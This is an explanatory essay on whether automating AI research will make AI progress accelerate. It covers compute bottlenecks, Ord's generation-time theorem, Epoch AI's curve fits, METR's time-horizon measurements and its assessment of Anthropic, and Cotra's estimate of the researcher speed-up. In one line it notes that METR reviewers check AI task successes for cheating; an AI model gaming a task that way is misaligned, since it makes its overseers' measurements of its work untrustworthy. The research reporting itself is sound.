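Feedback through chips and the wider economy could make up for weak returns in software. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives subjective estimates of the chance that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combined several loops, including one in which higher output pays for more research, much as higher output supported a larger population in Kremer's model. In their simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years.

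### Whether a shortage of compute would stop the loop

AI researchers need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If the number of AI researchers grew a millionfold while the computing available for experiments stayed the same, most of them might have nothing useful to do. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how well more thought can make up for the shortage of computing, for instance by helping researchers choose experiments more carefully or run them on smaller models.

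*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop can explode whenever λ is greater than β, as in the simple equation. If it is below 1, compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. In that case, human researchers could set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

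Two estimates of how easily labor and compute replace each other use records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, so the way companies changed their mix of the two shows how easily one replaces the other. The first estimate put the elasticity of substitution at 2.58, which means that labor can readily replace compute. The second counted experiments close to the size of the largest models instead of raw compute. Such experiments became more expensive relative to wages because the largest models kept growing. This estimate was -0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra researchers would be useless without extra experiments.

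The two results support opposite conclusions, and neither is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one per company per year. They had no data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. An error in that fraction would not matter if the true fraction stayed constant, but if it changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Intermediate values would allow a large but limited acceleration. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula that corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.83. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers, software progress would initially be about 30 times as fast as today, but it could not speed up further without more compute. Epoch AI, which Davidson quotes, argued that any acceleration would last only until compute ran short, but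 conceded that nobody had a good estimate of when that would happen.

More efficient software can also ease the shortage. If it halves the computing each experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Both inputs then grow together, and the condition for an explosion is again that λ is greater than β. This works only if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers must test ideas on models near the largest size, and developers use each gain in efficiency to train more powerful models, the number of useful experiments does not rise.

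Training has a similar problem. In a study that Tadepalli cites, Hans Gundlach and colleagues traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefits don't depend on scale. Automated researchers might therefore find better algorithms that help little until someone builds more data centers. Data could also run short, since many improvements in AI have come from better training data.

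Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that could settle much of the dispute. A company would randomly vary how much labor and compute its research teams get and measure their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Ord's generation-time theorem

The equations above let each improvement speed up research the moment it appears. In practice, developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time, and shows that a singularity requires two things:

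- The generation times must add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.
- The gains from all the trips must add up to more than any finite amount.

The first condition is much harder to meet. If every trip takes at least some fixed time, however short, only finitely many can happen before any given date. Each trip adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date, however large the gains. But if the trips get shorter quickly enough, even tiny gains are enough. In Ord's example, the nth trip has a generation time of 1/n^1.01 and a gain of 1/n, which produces a singularity even though the gains keep shrinking. If the generation times are 1/n instead, there is no singularity, whatever the gains.

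When r = 1.2, a fixed generation time makes a large difference. In the continuous equation, efficiency becomes infinite after 14.4 years. If improvements instead take effect only when a new model comes out, every six months, and research continues at the old model's pace until then, efficiency grows about 8,000-fold in 14.5 years. Growth is still superexponential, meaning the doubling time keeps shrinking, but efficiency never becomes infinite.

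Solomonoff's and Moravec's models meet the first condition because faster computers finish the same research in less time. Running more AI researchers at the same speed does not have this effect. A million extra copies may design a better model, but they cannot make a three-month training run finish sooner unless they find a faster way to train.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades to develop, and a better method for the main stage of training takes months. An AI system can rewrite its surrounding software, such as its instructions and tools, in seconds. But this changes only a small part of the system, and the improvements would soon run out if the model itself stayed the same. Slower cycles of improvement include work that greater intelligence can shorten but not skip,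 such as building factories and running experiments. Training runs for the largest models have been getting longer.

Growth can still be extremely fast when generation time reaches a floor. It becomes linear if each trip adds a fixed amount of capability. If each trip multiplies capability by a fixed factor, it becomes exponential, at a rate that depends on the floor. Suppose the first trip takes a year, each later trip takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and every trip doubles capability. Without a floor, capability becomes infinite after ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, the trips stop getting shorter after a little over nine years, when capability has grown about 17-million-fold. It then doubles every month, or grows about 4,000-fold a year.

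Ord considers this path quite plausible. Progress would begin at the steady exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerate as AI shortened the loop, and settle into a much faster exponential once the loop could get no shorter. It would later level off as AI approached the limits of its hardware, algorithms or data.

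## Whether AI progress is exponential or accelerating

If AI is already shortening the research loop, as on the path Ord finds plausible, progress should be getting faster. In 2026, two groups looked for a speed-up. Epoch AI compared models from many developers, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from one developer, Anthropic. Both found that progress had sped up, but it is harder to tell whether the rate rose once or is still rising.

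### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April, used four measures of ability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with results going back to GPT-3.5 in March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time
- an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks
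- an index of results on WeirdML V2, a set of machine learning problems that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

The mathematics benchmarks differ in difficulty, so Epoch AI put them on one scale with a method from educational testing. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is 1/(1 + e^(-a(θ - b))), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

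Epoch AI then fitted eight curves to each measure. In the table, y is the score, t is the number of years since the first result, and the other letters are constants.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning models and other models | Constant for each type of model |
| Piecewise line | One line, or a line with one break | Constant, with at most one change |
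| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ - t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The time-horizon scores are logarithms, so a straight line through them means that the horizon grows exponentially, and the exponential curve means that it grows double-exponentially.

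Curves with more constants usually fit past data better, so Epoch AI scored each curve on how well it predicted later results. It fitted the curve to results up to a cutoff date, measured its error on the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The earliest cutoff was January 2024 for time horizons and January 2025 for WeirdML. The main score was the typical error over the six months after each cutoff, a period that Epoch AI chose in advance.

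Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI therefore prepared the data in four ways, one of which draws a straight line between each record-setting model and the next. Its main conclusions held in all four. It also removed single results, or blocks containing a tenth of the data, to see whether a different curve would then fit best.

Progress on the ECI, time horizons and mathematics had clearly sped up compared with a single line through the results since 2023. Using separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions across these three measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, began at a higher level than other models and improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, the single line predicted best, possibly because developers had not focused their training on working under such tight limits.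 But only about a year of WeirdML results came before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

The comparison does not identify one correct curve, because several of the bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures. The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, because Epoch AI already knew that reasoning models had changed the field, which a forecaster at the start of 2024 did not know.

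### A new method or continuing acceleration

With reasoning models, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its successes and failures. At about the same time, they let models do more computation for each answer. A change of method like this can raise scores once, or it can also make later progress faster, but neither is the same as a rate of progress that keeps rising. In this made-up example, the new method arrives after year 2.

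| Year | One-off jump | Steeper line | Continuing acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 108 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 121 |
| 3 | 145 | 140 | 139 |
| 4 | 155 | 160 | 162 |
| 5 | 165 | 180 | 190 |
| 6 | 175 | 200 | 223 |

The steeper line and the accelerating curve stay within two points of each other for four years before diverging. Epoch AI had less than two years of results from reasoning models, so its data could not distinguish the line from the curve.

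How long the speed-up can last depends on its cause. Reinforcement learning at first used a small share of training computing, so developers could increase it much faster than their total computing. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total. For progress to keep accelerating, there must be either a cause that gets stronger as models improve, such as AI doing more of the research, or a series of new methods that each raise the rate again.

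### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced time horizons as a way to express AI ability in human terms. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
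2. An AI model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for successes that came from cheating.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that gives the model's chance of success for each task length.
4. The model's time horizon is the length at which this chance is 50 percent.

METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take people that long. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. The success rate is an average across tasks. Among those that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so they reflect a new contractor's pace more than an experienced employee's.

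Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the test from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the trend.

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
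| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The doubling time is about four months for models since 2023 and three for models since 2024. Some of this drop comes from the choice of tasks. The enlarged task set lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the trend steeper for the same models. But the original tasks also give shorter doubling times for later models. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

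Errors in the human times matter less for the trend than for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results with allowances for failed human attempts and uncertain times. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent, although a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time itself could be wrong if the error grew with task length, for example because METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The published data cannot rule this out.

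Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, while difficulty rises steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 3.5 minutes in early 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. The best models passed through this easier range between those dates, which may account for some of the faster doubling but cannot account for the rapid growth since then.

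METR's test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or longer, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of those. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, gave the example of Claude Opus 4.6 in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, a horizon would take more than 15 months to grow from the bottom of that interval to the top. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

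On November 20, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### The argument for superexponential horizons

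*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, projected that time horizons would grow faster than exponentially. The argument is that an AI system able to do tasks of any length at least half the time would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. If such a system is possible, horizons must grow faster than exponentially at some stage.

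Another, more practical reason to expect this is that each doubling of project length may require fewer new skills than the last. Someone who can plan a one-year project, notice mistakes and correct them can probably manage a two-year project without learning much more.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 5 hours, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. After 26 months, the tenth doubling brings the horizon to 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. At a constant doubling time, reaching that horizon would take 40 months, by which point the accelerating horizon would be infinite.

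The end-point argument does not establish when the acceleration should begin. Horizons could grow exponentially until they reached several years and then jump, for instance if a new method let models learn on the job. The infinite value may also result from how the scale is defined, as Ord argues, since a system that succeeds at 51 percent of very long tasks has an infinite horizon but still fails at almost half of them.

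The forecast date also depends heavily on how much the doubling time is assumed to shrink. If each doubling took 5 percent less time than the last instead of 10, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months instead of 40. The date does not depend on the starting horizon, so a model with a one-minute horizon and the same doubling times would also reach an infinite horizon in 40 months. This seems implausible, because a forecast of human-level AI should probably depend on how capable AI is today.

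Early evidence was against faster-than-exponential growth. METR found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) compared it with the *AI 2027* curve, which gave a horizon of 4 hours at 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. GPT-5's horizon was 25 minutes, so it would have had to grow almost tenfold in less than five months to match the curve.

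Later results were more favorable to the forecast's general idea, because doubling times got shorter. But Epoch AI's best fit for time horizons, and for the two other measures that sped up, was a pair of straight lines. For time horizons, this means two periods of ordinary exponential growth at different rates.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked for a speed-up at one company. Over eleven weeks, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use. They measured progress mainly with AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, and included unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures.

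| Quantity | METR's estimate |
|---|---|
| Pace of progress on well-specified tasks, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |
| Growth of AECI since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate | 1.9 times, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| The same comparison with other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same comparison with models from all developers | 1.4 times |
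| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | Perhaps 80 percent |

METR offered two explanations for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. Anthropic's earlier progress may have been faster than its scores suggested, in which case the true speed-up is probably smaller than 1.9. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make those models a poor guide to Anthropic's pace.

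METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It was much less certain how much AI had contributed, and thought other factors had probably contributed to the first part of the acceleration in late 2025. AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

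Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. The reasons for the 80 percent figure are also missing, so the public has to trust METR about the link between AI and the acceleration. The evidence for the acceleration itself is better, because METR published its comparison of AECI scores.

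Anthropic had been more cautious in public. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

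Anthropic's scores might also reflect a one-off change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos arrived, with the same rate of progress before and after, but the unreleased models scored too high for that. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before fitted well. This resembles Epoch AI's reasoning split, and a year of scores from one company is too little data to distinguish a steeper line from an accelerating curve.

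The choice of baseline may also exaggerate the change. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so more than half of METR's baseline period came before the company adopted the faster method. Some of the 1.9 could reflect the same change that Epoch AI already found.

### Cotra's estimate of the researcher speed-up

If AI doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers much more than twofold, because progress depends on more than their work. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated the researchers' speedup in three steps. She had not worked on METR's assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

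The first step separates the contribution of better methods from that of more computing. A model's ability depends on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add on a logarithmic scale. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires methods to contribute three, a threefold increase. If methods had instead contributed two units and computing one, doubling the total from three to six would require methods to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much. Cotra used a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty about METR's figures.

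The second step separates researchers' labor from the compute used for their experiments. Cotra assumed that the two matter equally and that progress in methods is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of compute. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the pace of progress takes four times as much labor, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the number of human researchers keeps growing at about the old rate. AI therefore has to provide more and more help just to keep progress at its new pace. Cotra thought the necessary speed-up might be about tenfold after several months. She meant that each researcher would work as if they had ten days for every day in the outside world, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers.

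The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. If methods and computing originally contributed equally, then for overall progress to be s times as fast, methods must improve 2s - 1 times as fast and researchers must work (2s - 1)² times as fast, before the third step.

| Overall speed-up from AI | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
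| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR would not have been surprised by an overall figure of 1.3 or 3, so its data are compatible with anything from a modest to a large increase in researchers' speed.

The square-root formula matters just as much, since economists disagree about how well labor can replace compute. If progress in methods grew only with the fourth root of labor, tripling that progress would take 81 times as much labor. Nobody has evidence of a speed-up that large, so it would then be more reasonable to conclude that METR had overestimated AI's share of the acceleration.

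Cotra noted that Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, close to her own result. She warned that if each round of improvement keeps speeding up the next, an extrapolation she called naive gives superintelligence within a year.

The *AI 2027* team also changed its forecasts. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures to mean that AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times, which put the real world five months ahead of the team's scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this below 4 percent. The team now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

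Lifland and colleagues reached that date by several methods. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own speed-up gave mid-2028. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line, which assumes no further acceleration, gave a date in 2027. If the threshold is that close, AI could reach it at a constant rate of progress, as in the computing-power explanation. But several of the other methods start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

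### Clear answers, surveys and real work

Most of the evidence for acceleration comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. This makes the tasks easy to measure and well suited to reinforcement learning, so AI should improve fastest on them. Epoch AI warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its employees considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter for the feedback loop because research involves choosing which questions to pursue, and it can take months to find out whether a choice was good.

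Surveys of researchers are also a poor check. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. In METR's experiment in early 2025, experienced software developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Those developers had weaker models and less practice with them than Anthropic's staff have now, but the experiment is still a good reason not to treat the reported 12-fold speed-up as confirmation of Cotra's estimate.

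In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data that OpenAI and Google had published about the use of AI for real work inside their companies. He extrapolated a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for September 2026. This was 133 times his estimate from OpenAI's data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's figure had grown much more slowly from June to October than either *AI 2027* or the extrapolated METR trend implied.

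The comparison overstates the gap in some ways. Naam estimated the 26.7 hours from ECI scores, and METR did not measure it. When he compared the same models on both sides, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. An 80 percent horizon also drops sharply if some tasks are impossible, for example because the instructions leave out necessary information. If 15 percent of tasks are impossible, a model has to succeed on 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall.

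OpenAI's results look better if a lower success rate is acceptable. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimated that the company's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. This is rapid progress on real research, but an agent that fails on more than half of such tasks still needs people to check its work, which limits how much time it saves.

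Sales, a broader sign of whether AI is useful outside the laboratory, also seem to be accelerating. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. But OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold. As Anthropic's share increases, the total grows faster even if neither company speeds up, just as world computing capacity grew faster when its faster-growing part came to make up most of it.

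Faster progress in AI need not produce equally fast change in society. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that how fast people and institutions adapt will matter more than how fast AI improves. They regard AI as transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly. They also think AI may automate AI research, but they do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

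The argument that slow adoption will delay AI's effects is strongest for work that depends on many people and rules. A hospital that adopts an AI system has to test it, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a better model does little to shorten those steps. AI companies face fewer such delays in their own research because they can use a new model internally before they release it. AI progress could therefore accelerate for some time before most of the economy began to change much faster than it does now.
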